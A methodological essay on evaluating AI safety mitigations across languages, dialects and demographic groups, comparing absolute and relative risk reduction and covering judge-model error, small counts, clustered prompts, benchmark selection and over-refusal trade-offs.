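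### How often the two scales disagree

We can use the other three studies to count roughly how often the intervention had a larger effect in a non-English language than in English, first in percentage points and then as a ratio. The count covers each model and non-English language with published rates. For the harmless fine-tuning, both rates come from the same fine-tuned model.

| Intervention | Comparisons with English | Base rate as a multiple of English | Scales disagree |
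|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment, four models | 20 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 2 |
| Safety training, Apertus-8B | 59 | 0.9 to 5.8 | 10 |
| Safety training, Olmo-3-7B | 59 | 3.2 to 30 | 8 |
| Safety training, Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 0.5 to 3.1 | 39 |
| Harmless fine-tuning, three models | 12 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 3 |

Relative and absolute risk reduction lead to different conclusions in 62 of 209 comparisons (30%). In Liang and colleagues' weight edit to Llama-3.2-1B, this happens for six of the seven languages other than English, because the edit removed all six unsafe English responses, which is a 100% relative reduction but only six fewer responses.

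When the two measures disagree, the language with the higher base rate always has the larger absolute risk reduction (ARR) and the smaller relative risk reduction (RRR). This follows from ARR = p0 × RRR, where p0 is the base rate, because a language with a smaller RRR can have a larger ARR only if its base rate is higher. In 58 of the 62 cases, the language with the higher base rate was not English. An evaluator who reported only percentage points would have concluded that the intervention helped the other language more than English in those 58 cases, even though it removed a smaller share of that language's harmful output.

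Suppose another language's base rate is m times the English one, with m above 1. If the intervention helps in both languages, the scales disagree when:

1 / m < (RRR in that language) / (RRR in English) < 1

If m is 1.1, the two scales disagree only when the other language's RRR is between 91% and 100% of the English one. If m is 3, that range widens to between 33% and 100%. Different base rates therefore make disagreement possible but don't guarantee it. Olmo-3-7B had the largest differences in base rates but few disagreements, because its RRR in English was only 77% and most other languages had larger reductions than English on both scales.

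The overall figure of 30% depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, whose RRR was higher in English (98%) than in any other language. Comparisons within a model also share one English result, so they aren't independent, and a small error in that result could change many of them together. For Llama, the count is fairly robust, because English would still have the highest RRR even if its rate after training were 0.5%, the top of its confidence interval.

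Many of the disagreements are also too small to matter. In Apertus-8B, the ten languages concerned have RRRs between 76% and 83%, compared with 84% in English, and rounding could explain a few of the disagreements. The gaps are wider in the other two models. Among the 39 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest RRR is 71%, in Estonian. In Olmo-3-7B, training lowered ASR in Armenian from 5.4% to 4.3%, a slightly larger drop in percentage points than in English, but it removed only 20% of the harmful responses.

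## What published evaluations show across demographic and dialect groups

Risk reductions are harder to calculate for demographic groups than for languages, because few demographic evaluations publish rates both with and without a mitigation. None of the studies below gives both rates of harmful model output for two or more groups of users, but two give before-and-after figures for groups that the output is about, which allows a few comparisons.

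### The person asking and the person described

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), distinguishes "first-person" fairness to the user from "third-person" fairness to people whom a system ranks or assesses. In its example, a user called Lakisha asks a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, and the chatbot could treat either of them unfairly. Evaluators can signal a user's group through a name, a stated identity or a dialect. The group that the output is about usually appears in the request.

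*Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) adds a third case, where a developer tells the model to speak as a member of a group. Results from these persona tests may not apply to users who belong to that group. In Llama-2-70B, stating the user's identity often made responses safer, but assigning the model a persona made them less safe for most identities.

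When an evaluator sends the same prompts under different names, users' base rates can differ only by chance or because the model responds differently to the names. In real use, people also write differently and ask for different things. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names misses those differences.

Base rates for the groups that a model's output is about depend partly on which groups the model learned to protect. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 43,961 prompts designed to elicit hateful text about 16 minority groups. In English, the models resisted attacks on Black people 12 percentage points more often than average and attacks on disabled people 8 points less often. Brito and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by American debates, but they did not examine that data.

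*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that raw refusal rates can mislead, because some groups appear more often in toxic test prompts and others in harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 20% of those about another are, the overall refusal rates are 74% and 26%, even though the model treats the groups identically.

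### One set of rates fits many possible effects

Most demographic evaluations test only the finished model. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), for example, compares safety rates across ethnic and religious groups in China and the United States. Such comparisons can show that outcomes are unequal, but not whether a mitigation caused the inequality, reduced it or left it unchanged.

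Vijjini and colleagues found an especially large gap when they told Llama-3.1-8B who its user was and asked it to tailor its answers to that person's background. On prompts it should have refused, its responses were safe 62% of the time for Hispanic users and 85% for Caucasian users, so the unsafe rates were 38% and 15%. The table gives four invented pairs of rates that the model could have had before its safety training.

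| Unsafe before training (Hispanic, Caucasian) | ARR (points) | RRR | Larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76%, 30% | 38 and 15 | 50% and 50% | Hispanic users by ARR, equal by RRR |
| 61%, 38% | 23 and 23 | 38% and 61% | Equal by ARR, Caucasian users by RRR |
| 50%, 50% | 12 and 35 | 24% and 70% | Caucasian users on both |
| 90%, 20% | 52 and 5 | 58% and 25% | Hispanic users on both |

All four end at 38% and 15%, so we can't determine from the published rates which is closest to the truth. The gap also depends on the wording of the prompt. With the study's standard wording, the spread in safety scores across identities was a quarter as large.

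It isn't obvious that the higher unsafe rate harms Hispanic users, either. Dangerous medical advice would harm the person who asked for it, but hateful text would mostly harm the people it describes.

Vijjini and colleagues look at earlier stages of training, but they summarise the results as a standard deviation across identities. In all three model families they examined, the spread in safety was largest after pretraining and shrank with later training. This does not necessarily mean that treatment became more equal, because the same relative reduction for every identity would also shrink the standard deviation while leaving the ratios between identities unchanged.

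They also tried telling the model not to let the user's identity affect its reasoning or safety. This appeared to halve the combined spread in safety and utility, from 3.53 to 1.84. But their appendix lists spreads of 1.73 for safety and 1.15 for utility in the undefended model, which combine to only 2.1, so I suspect the real improvement was much smaller. The spread in safety alone stayed about the same under most of the instructions they tried.

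### Stereotypes before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's study comes closest to a before-and-after test by user identity. Eloundou and colleagues took real ChatGPT prompts and generated responses for users with typically female and typically male names. GPT-4o, which was not told who had received which response, then judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Chance produces some stereotyped pairs, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype. On random chats, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model.

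Eloundou and colleagues then compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, on 18 kinds of task and a random sample of chats. Stereotyping fell in every task, and the best-fit line for stereotyping after training against stereotyping before it has a slope of 0.21. (The chart's caption swaps the axes, which would mean that training made stereotyping worse.) If the line passes close to the origin, training removed about 79% of net stereotyping. The researchers describe the final rates as roughly 3 to 12 times smaller, so the RRR ranged from about 67% to 92%.

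These reductions are measured for each task. The net rate compares responses to women and men, so neither group has its own rate, and a fall from 1% to 0.2% could come from changes in the responses to women, to men or to both. In the final GPT-4o-mini, gender stereotypes were most common for White-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones, but the before-and-after results aren't broken down by race, so they don't show whether training helped some racial groups more than others.

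*Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) tests methods for adjusting a model's sensitivity to toxic language to match each user's. The best method differed by race, and one method made the match worse for users of mixed race. The paper measures error in matching users' preferences, so its results don't translate into an ARR or RRR for harmful output.

### Which readers benefit when moderators remove comments

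Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, define an absolute and a relative reduction for each audience group, though they study human moderation rather than an AI filter. They used 16,221 Americans' ratings of 102,463 online comments to simulate teams of 20 moderators. For each group of readers, they calculated how much removing comments lowered the average toxicity that the group perceived.

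The reductions reported in the paper's text are relative. Across four realistic mixes of moderators, perceived toxicity fell by 9.3% to 11.4% for lesbian, gay and bisexual readers and by 14% to 18% for other readers. Black readers had the smallest reductions of any racial group, at 10.6% to 13.5%.

The gap by sexuality probably exists in absolute terms too. When heterosexual moderators dominated the team, perceived toxicity fell by about 10% for lesbian, gay and bisexual readers and 18% for heterosexual readers. The absolute reductions would be equal only if lesbian, gay and bisexual readers perceived 1.8 times as much toxicity to begin with, which seems unlikely because both groups rated comments from the same pool. With a mostly male team modelled on Reddit's moderators, the reduction was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. Chen and Lee found that women did not rate the same comments as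 more toxic than men did, so women's absolute reduction was probably smaller too.

### Before-and-after rates for groups in the output

Brito and colleagues used preference optimization to train Llama-3.2-1B, the model that Liang and colleagues edited, to refuse hateful requests. They left every prompt about Native Americans out of training and then tested the model on those prompts. In a separate run, they held out one jailbreak technique instead.

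*Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) gives the share of answers that resisted bias before and after fine-tuning, in categories such as age and profession. The table counts all other answers as biased, and its age and profession rows come from one model.

| Tested on | Harmful or biased before | After | ARR (points) | RRR | Safe-response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
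| Native Americans (held out) | 68% | 27% | 41 | 60% | 2.3 |
| Jailbreak technique (held out) | 94% | 61% | 33 | 35% | 6.5 |
| Age | 84.4% | 39.0% | 45 | 54% | 3.9 |
| Profession | 71.9% | 23.1% | 49 | 68% | 2.7 |

In both studies, the two main scales give the same order and the safe-response ratio reverses it. Brito and colleagues' training carried over better to the unseen group than to the unseen technique on both main scales, but worse on the safe-response ratio, which measures how many times more often the model resisted an attack after training.

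They present this training as a way to reduce inequality between groups. The result shows that protection can spread to a group absent from the training data. But whether inequality fell depends on how much the other groups gained, and the main results don't include before-and-after rates for them.

*Bias Testing and Mitigation* concludes that fine-tuning worked best in the categories that started with the most bias, such as age and profession. This may be true only when the reduction is measured in percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning cut the share of biased answers about profession by 42% (from 51.7% to 30.1%), while gender and race both ended with less than 2% of answers biased. Unless those two categories started below about 3.5%, their RRRs were larger than the one for profession. A category such as age also combines bias against old and young people, so its score can't show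 which group benefited.

Brito and colleagues also argue that larger models protect groups less equally. Qwen's 1.7B model resisted about 2% of attacks, whichever group they targeted. The 32B model resisted 31% of attacks targeting Black people but 7% of those targeting people with mental disabilities. Although a larger model is not a mitigation, its effect can be compared across groups in the same way. Almost every attack succeeded on the small model, so the base rates were nearly equal. The larger model's improvement was several times as large for Black people as for people with mental disabilities, in both absolute and relative terms.

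Some debiasing methods help one group and harm another, whether the change is measured in relative or absolute terms. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten models and found that reducing bias in one category, such as gender, often affected others, such as religion. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that asking Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answers improved results for nationality and physical appearance but worsened them for sexual orientation.

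### False refusals by persona

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how often 16 models refused harmless requests with 15 personas, using the same requests without a persona as the control. The table shows results for the task with the most refusals, rating how offensive a text is.

| Model | Refused without persona | Refused with persona | Increase (points) | Refusal ratio | Answer ratio |
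|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 75.0% | 87.4% | 12 | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.4% | 23.5% | 14 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.03% | 13.2% | 13 | over 300 | 0.87 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0% | 17.3% | 17 | undefined | 0.83 |

Adding a persona raised refusals by a similar number of percentage points across models. Llama2-13B was the least affected when measured by the refusal ratio, but it was also the only model to stop answering half of the questions it had answered without a persona.

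Within a model, all personas share the same persona-free control, so every scale ranks the personas in the same order. The refusal rate, averaged over all models and the two more sensitive tasks, was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. The choice of model and task affected the refusal rate more than the persona did, and Llama3.2-3B refused almost nothing.

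These figures measure the effect of adding a persona, not the effect of safety training, so they don't show whether training disadvantaged some personas more than others. The prompts also assign the identities to the model rather than the user, so the rates may not match what Black or white users experience.

### African American English in reward models and filters

Research on dialect bias predates today's chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 finding that toxicity detectors were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and two 2021 papers on the brittleness of methods for detoxifying language models. More recent studies have looked for bias at other stages of development. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes evidence that data filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text. It also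 suggests that alignment may suppress bias when a user states their race but leave it in place when only their dialect implies it.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give the better ones. They used rules to translate 1,843 test items into African American English. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17.

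Here too, the size of the drop depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. Two of the models each lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, but errors rose by about 40% in the more accurate one (from 12% to 17%) and by about 18% in the other (from 28% to 33%).

If a reward model is less accurate in a dialect, safety training that relies on it could work less well for people who use that dialect. Mire and colleagues didn't train chatbots with these reward models, so the size of any effect is unknown. Their evidence that reward models score mainstream English higher is also mixed. All 17 models did so on the translated items, but 11 scored African American English higher on text written by people. The rule-based translations may have sounded unnatural, and the human-written texts had no prompts, so both sets of scores are hard to interpret.

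*Not Safe for All* (2026) offers more direct evidence about a mitigation by testing safety filters for image generators on five dialects of English. One filter wrongly flagged harmless prompts in African American English, while another missed harmful content phrased in it. A filter's RRR is roughly its recall, so lower recall in one dialect means a smaller relative reduction there, even without an unfiltered run for comparison. The paper uses the same content in each dialect, so the difference can't come from one group asking for subtler harm.

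## Measurement errors that create or hide subgroup differences

Most published rates of harmful output depend on judge models. These models are classifiers, so they can also work better in some languages and dialects than in others. Judge errors, small counts, repeated prompts and the way benchmarks choose their prompts can all make a mitigation seem to work differently across subgroups when it doesn't, or hide a real difference.

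### A judge that is equally accurate in both groups

A judge's sensitivity is its recall on harmful outputs, and its specificity is the share of safe outputs that it labels safe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two determine the rate that an evaluator sees:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

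With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the judge's measured rate is 0.85 times the true rate plus 5 percentage points, the judge's false-alarm rate. The table shows the resulting rates for the invented filter.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 40% to 20% | 4% to 2% |
| Observed rates | 39% to 22% | 8.4% to 6.7% |
| True and observed risk ratio | 0.50, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| True and observed ARR (points) | 20, 17 | 2, 1.7 |

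The filter halved harmful output in both groups, but the reduction appears to be 44% in group A and only 20% in group B. A forest that splits on risk ratios to avoid tracking base rates would track them anyway.

The observed ARR is 0.85 times the true ARR in both groups, because the 5 points cancel in the subtraction. A judge with constant accuracy therefore makes real differences in ARR smaller and harder to detect, but groups with equal true ARRs will still have equal observed ones, apart from chance.

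False alarms cause all of the distortion in the risk ratio. If the judge raised no false alarms, the observed ratio would be correct even if it missed half of the harmful outputs. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would make group B's observed ratio 0.61.

False alarms can also hide a real difference. If a better filter removed all harmful output in group B, the observed rate would fall only from 8.4% to 5%, a risk ratio of 0.60. That looks slightly worse than the result in group A, where the filter removed half of the harmful output.

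### Judges outside English

Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of their filter on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, so differences in content can't explain why its accuracy varied by language. Suppose an evaluator used this filter as the judge when testing a mitigation that lowers harmful output from 20% to 10% in every language.

| Language | Safe responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Observed rates | ARR (points) | Risk ratio |
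|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 22.8% to 13.8% | 9.1 | 0.60 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 25.6% to 17.8% | 7.8 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 25.8% to 19.3% | 6.5 | 0.75 |

Both scales now show a difference that doesn't exist.

Studies of general-purpose judges disagree about how large the problem is. For *TukaBench*, a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label each of 1,500 responses as harmful, refused or off-target. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges did slightly better on average, but Amharic was still their worst language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that judges usually matched human labels more than 85% of the time, but did worse in Igbo.

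The results for South Asian languages are more encouraging. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), agreement on safe versus unsafe had a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average of only 0.63 across languages, but its judge had to choose between four labels.

None of these agreement figures can go into the formula, which needs sensitivity and specificity separately. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared only totals. Human raters called 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, which the paper describes as a 4.6% discrepancy. The judge could have made 14 false alarms and no misses, or 40 false alarms and 26 misses. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual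 Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that pooled agreement figures across languages or relied on a figure from English.

Researchers also disagree about whether to translate responses before judging them. Hawkins and colleagues translated them into English and assumed that imperfect translations would rarely change the label. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) judged them in the original language because this was more accurate in preliminary tests.

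Judges sometimes disagree because they define harmful output differently. Neuwinger and colleagues rechecked 5,000 responses with other judges, which agreed only moderately with the main judge on harmful output (kappa of 0.40 and 0.46). The main judge was stricter and counted partly compliant answers as harmful. Safety training reduced harmful output under every judge, but the size of the reduction varied.

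Liang and colleagues' weight edit to Llama-3.2-1B had an RRR of 56% in Chinese and 20% in Bengali. False alarms probably don't explain this gap. If the Chinese figure is right and the edit worked equally well in Bengali, the judge would have had to flag 37% of safe Bengali responses. At the 12.8% false-alarm rate in the Hindi row above, the corrected Bengali RRR would be 25%.

### When the mitigation changes the judge's accuracy

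The calculations so far assume that the judge is equally accurate before and after the mitigation. Fine-tuning can break this assumption by changing how the model writes. Akinode and colleagues found that, in Igbo, GPT-4.1's judgments matched the human labels for 45% of GPT-4o's responses and 72% of GPT-5.2's.

Suppose safety training halves the rate of harmful output in group B, from 4% to 2%, but also makes the model write long, hedged refusals that lower the judge's specificity from 95% to 93%. The observed rate would rise from 8.4% to 8.7%, and the training would appear slightly harmful. In group A, the observed rate would still fall from 39% to 24%.

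An evaluator can correct for judge error by solving the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against estimating the judge's accuracy on one model's answers and applying that estimate to another's. On a set of biology questions, the denominator of this formula was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Using a single estimate for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

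The correction also needs a precise estimate of specificity when harmful output is rare. In group B, using the true specificity of 95% recovers the true rates exactly. An estimate of 94% gives a corrected risk ratio of 0.29, and 96% gives 0.61. The corrected ARR is 2.0 points in both cases. To estimate specificity with a standard error of one point, people would have to label about 475 safe responses in each language.

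Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge, and a method for deciding which responses people should label. Their variance formula implies that the best mix to label is about 17 safe responses for every harmful one for group B before the filter, and roughly equal numbers for group A.

### Six harmful responses, then none

The weight edit reduced unsafe English responses from six out of 313 to zero, a relative reduction of 100%. The usual confidence interval for a risk ratio can't be computed here, because its formula divides by the number of unsafe responses after the edit. A common fix adds half a response to each count, which gives an interval from 0.004 to 1.36, wide enough to include a risk ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

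An exact interval is more suitable. The two runs produced six harmful responses, none of them from the edited model. If the edited model truly accounted for 46% of harmful responses, the chance that none of the six came from it would be 2.5%. The upper limit for the risk ratio is therefore 0.46 / 0.54, or 0.85, and the interval for the RRR is 15% to 100%. This calculation assumes the two runs are independent.

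The RRR in Bengali was 20%, with an interval of about 6% to 31%, which overlaps the English one. This overlap doesn't rule out a difference (the earlier exact test gave a p-value of about 0.04), but the evidence for one is much weaker than it appears from the point estimates of 100% and 20%. The English ARR is estimated more precisely, at 1.9 points with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.1.

To show that the RRR in English is at least 90%, the evaluator would need about 39 harmful responses before the edit and none after it. At a base rate of 1.9%, that means running about 2,000 prompts.

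Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, fail when the count is zero because every resample also has a count of zero. Neuwinger and colleagues found no harmful responses from Olmo-3.1-32B to 200 English requests and report an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. The exact interval is 0.0% to 1.8%. The model's average rate on translated requests was 13.7%, which is probably at least seven times the English rate, but the results don't show that the model is perfectly safe in English.

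All these intervals assume the judge is right. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge's measured rate is zero, no one can put a limit on the true rate without independent human labels. The correction formula doesn't help, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero.

### Prompts that share a source

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts run with and without a mitigation, 60 went from harmful to safe and 18 went the other way, so the ARR was 4.2 points. If an analyst treats the two runs as separate samples, the standard error is 1.20 points. A paired analysis, which uses only the 78 prompts that changed, gives 0.87 points. Ignoring the pairing here loses as much precision as discarding almost half of the prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors whenever models answer the same questions.

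Translating questions creates a second kind of dependence between responses. The eight-language test of the weight edit has 2,504 responses per run but only 313 source questions, and a question that draws a harmful answer in Thai is more likely to draw one in Japanese. If the correlation between translations of a question is ρ, the variance of an average over m languages is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. With eight languages and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so an average over the 2,504 responses is only as precise as one over about 800 independent responses.

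The effect can be much larger. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 200 English requests into as many as 180,000 translated variants. The average attack success rate on these variants was 10.1% for Apertus-8B. Treating 180,000 variants as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. Neuwinger and colleagues instead resampled whole requests, together with all their variants, and got an interval from 8.4% to 11.9%, about 12 times as wide as the interval that assumes independence. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for evaluations, cites clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones when models answer the same item repeatedly.

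Ignoring shared questions makes an average over languages look too certain. It usually makes a comparison between languages look too uncertain, because a question that is hard in both Chinese and Indonesian adds the same amount to each rate and mostly cancels out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, which it calls the standard remedy for clustered data. If each resampled question keeps its results in every language and both conditions, one bootstrap accounts for both kinds of dependence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each round to include uncertainty about the judge.

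Fine-tuning adds another source of variation because training the same model again can give a different result. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on another model's refusals four times, each with a different random seed. The share of unsafe responses was 12.5% before training and 13.9%, 11.9%, 11.7% and 12.0% after the four runs. Someone who had only the first run would conclude that the training made the model less safe, and testing it on more prompts would not correct that impression.

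### How a benchmark chose its prompts

A base rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. The StrongREJECT questions used to test the weight edit were ones that major providers' models refused, presumably in English, which probably helps explain the 1.9% base rate in that test. By contrast, TukaBench built one of its prompt sets by discarding English prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, then translating the rest.

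GPT-5.2's results show how much the choice of prompts can matter. On direct translations of an older benchmark, its attack success rate was 1% in English and 8% in Yoruba. On the filtered set, the rates were 9.3% and 16.3%. The gap is seven points on both sets, but the Yoruba rate is eight times the English rate on the first and less than twice the English rate on the second. The first two rates come from only 100 prompts each, and the filtered prompts also cover different subjects, so selection explains only part of the change in the ratio.

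Selection distorts the ARR more directly than the risk ratio. Suppose a model's base rates on a pool of candidate questions are 20% in English and 40% in Yoruba, and an output filter halves both. A designer then keeps only the questions that a similar model refused in English, which lowers the base rates to 5% and 35%. If the filter still catches half of the harmful responses, the risk ratio stays at 0.5 in both languages, but the ARRs fall from 10 and 20 points to 2.5 and 17.5. The risk ratio would change too if the remaining questions drew subtler harmful answers that the filter was more likely to miss.

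### Replies that are neither harmful nor refusals

Models sometimes give garbled or irrelevant answers to harmful prompts in languages they handle less well. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked in Kannada for a phishing email and replied with facts about the Kannada language and the region's silk. Their table doesn't support a language gap, since 56% of responses in both English and Gujarati were neither refusals nor successful attacks, but they present replies like the Kannada one as a sign that safety breaks down outside English.

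Akinode and colleagues found that off-target replies, which they call deflections, made up 6.1% of responses in English and 20.1% in African languages, averaged over the models they tested. For GPT-3.5, whether there is a language gap depends on how these replies are counted.

| Treatment of off-target replies | Harmful in English | Harmful in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 39.9% | 38.1% |
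| Leave out | 41.5% | 68.2% |
| Count as harmful | 43.7% | 82.2% |

Published studies differ on this. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of unsafe responses by the number of all prompts, so an unintelligible reply lowers the rate just as a refusal does. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) discards replies that fail an automatic coherence check and counts every other reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. The reply about silk is fluent, so it would probably pass that check and count as a successful attack.

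Whether the harm rate is calculated over all replies or only intelligible ones affects the estimated effect of a mitigation that also changes the model's fluency. Suppose half of a model's replies in some language are intelligible and 30% of those are harmful, so 15% of all replies are harmful. Safety training halves the harmful share of intelligible replies to 15% but also makes 90% of replies intelligible. The harm rate over all replies falls only to 13.5%, a risk ratio of 0.90, compared with 0.50 among intelligible replies.

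Zhang and colleagues' results include a small example of the reverse, in which fluency got worse. In the three runs where the unsafe rate fell, it fell because more replies were invalid. The share of safe responses also fell, from 77% to between 71% and 72%, and the unsafe share of valid replies rose slightly, from 13.9% to between 14.1% and 14.3%.

An off-target reply gives an attacker nothing useful, so counting it as safe is reasonable for measuring immediate harm. But it is a misleading measure of whether safety training works in a language, because the next, more fluent version of the model may answer the question.

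### Searching many subgroups

Eight languages form 28 pairs. If a mitigation had the same ARR in all eight, and the estimates were independent and equally precise, at least one pair would still have about a 50% chance of differing with a p-value below 0.05. Searching over combinations of language, topic and jailbreak technique involves many more comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction, applied earlier to the LEADER trial, limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, so it is less strict and suits a search for differences to investigate further. For the weight edit to Llama-3.2-1B, 17 of the 28 differences in ARR are significant without correction, 16 with Benjamini–Hochberg and 9 with Bonferroni. These tests treat all the responses as independent. The difference between Chinese and Indonesian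 is significant with Benjamini–Hochberg but not with Bonferroni.

Neither correction addresses the choice of scale. Five of the nine pairs that remain significant after Bonferroni correction involve English, where the ARR could not have exceeded 1.9 points. The comparison on the log risk ratio excludes English because of its zero count. Seven of its 21 pairs remain significant, and all seven involve Hebrew or Bengali. The difference between Chinese and Bengali is not significant on this scale, though a paired analysis might change that.

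Correcting p-values doesn't fix the exaggerated estimates that result when an evaluator picks the most extreme subgroup. Suppose a filter lowers harmful output from 30% to 15% in each of 20 subgroups, with 313 prompts each. The true ARR is 15 points in every subgroup, but the smallest of the 20 estimates will be only about 9 points on average. Honest trees reduce this bias within a causal forest, but they don't prevent it when an evaluator picks the most extreme subgroup from the forest's output.

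The remedy is to choose a group on one set of prompts and test it on another. The second test needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it makes only one, and its estimate is free of the bias that comes from choosing a group for its large effect. All versions of a source question must stay in the same set, as they did when Neuwinger and colleagues separated their training and test data. Otherwise, a quirk of one question could produce the same false finding in both sets.

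Splitting an existing benchmark reduces statistical power. The difference in ARR between Chinese and Indonesian has a z of 2.4 with all 313 questions. With half the questions, the expected z would be about 1.7, even if the true difference were as large as the observed one. Writing new questions is better, and AI evaluators can do this far more easily than trialists can recruit new patients.

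## Which scale answers which question, and what to report

The scale a developer needs depends on the decision it has to make. In the invented example below, the same mitigation looks better in language A for some purposes and in language B for others.

### One mitigation in two languages

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 2% |
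| RRR | 90% | 30% |
| ARR | 0.09 points | 0.6 points |
| Harmful outputs before | 900 | 2,000 |
| Harmful outputs prevented | 810 | 600 |
| Harmful outputs remaining | 90 | 1,400 |
| Rate with the mitigation | 0.01% | 1.4% |

The RRR shows where the mitigation fails. It misses 10% of harmful outputs in A and 70% in B, so an engineer who wants to improve it should start with B. Raising B's RRR to 90% would prevent another 1,200 harmful outputs a month, while a perfect mitigation in A would prevent only 90 more.

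The ARR measures the benefit per request, which matters when each use of the mitigation consumes resources, such as the computing power for a second model that checks each answer. If the developer could check only 100,000 requests a month, it would prevent 600 harmful outputs by checking requests in B, or 90 by checking the same number in A.

If cost isn't a constraint but the developer can launch in only one language at first, the number of harmful outputs prevented is the better guide. That number is higher for A (810 versus 600) because A has nine times as many requests.

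The rate that remains after the mitigation shows who is still exposed. One request in 10,000 produces harmful output in A, compared with one in 71 in B. B's rate was 20 times A's before the mitigation and is 140 times A's with it. B accounts for a tenth of the requests but 94% of the remaining harmful outputs. If the developer had promised to keep every language below 0.5%, B would still miss that target with the mitigation in place, while A would have met it without the mitigation.

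### Weighing harm prevented against mistaken refusals

Suppose the mitigation also raises the share of requests that the model wrongly refuses from 0.1% to 0.3% in both languages. Over-refusal triples and harmful output in A falls by 90%, but we can't subtract one relative change from the other. The comparison is easy in absolute terms. The mitigation causes 1,800 extra refusals a month in A and 200 in B, which is 2.2 extra refusals for every harmful output prevented in A and one for every three prevented in B.

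If the developer considers one harmful output as bad as k mistaken refusals, then:

net benefit per request = k × ARR − increase in over-refusal rate

When k is 1, the mitigation does net harm in A and has a net benefit in B, even though its RRR is three times as high in A. When k is 10, it has a net benefit in both.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 provides real data for this kind of calculation. It gives results for each model through the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. In the table, the mitigation is the change from the API to claude.ai, and the last column is based on an assumption that 1% of requests are harmful.

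| Model | Harmful responses | ARR (points) | RRR | Rise in over-refusal (points) | Extra refusals per harmful response prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% to 0.47% | 4.9 | 91% | 0.34 | 7 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% to 0.46% | 2.6 | 85% | 0.58 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% to 0.80% | 2.5 | 76% | 0.95 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% to 1.46% | 2.2 | 60% | 0.38 | 17 |

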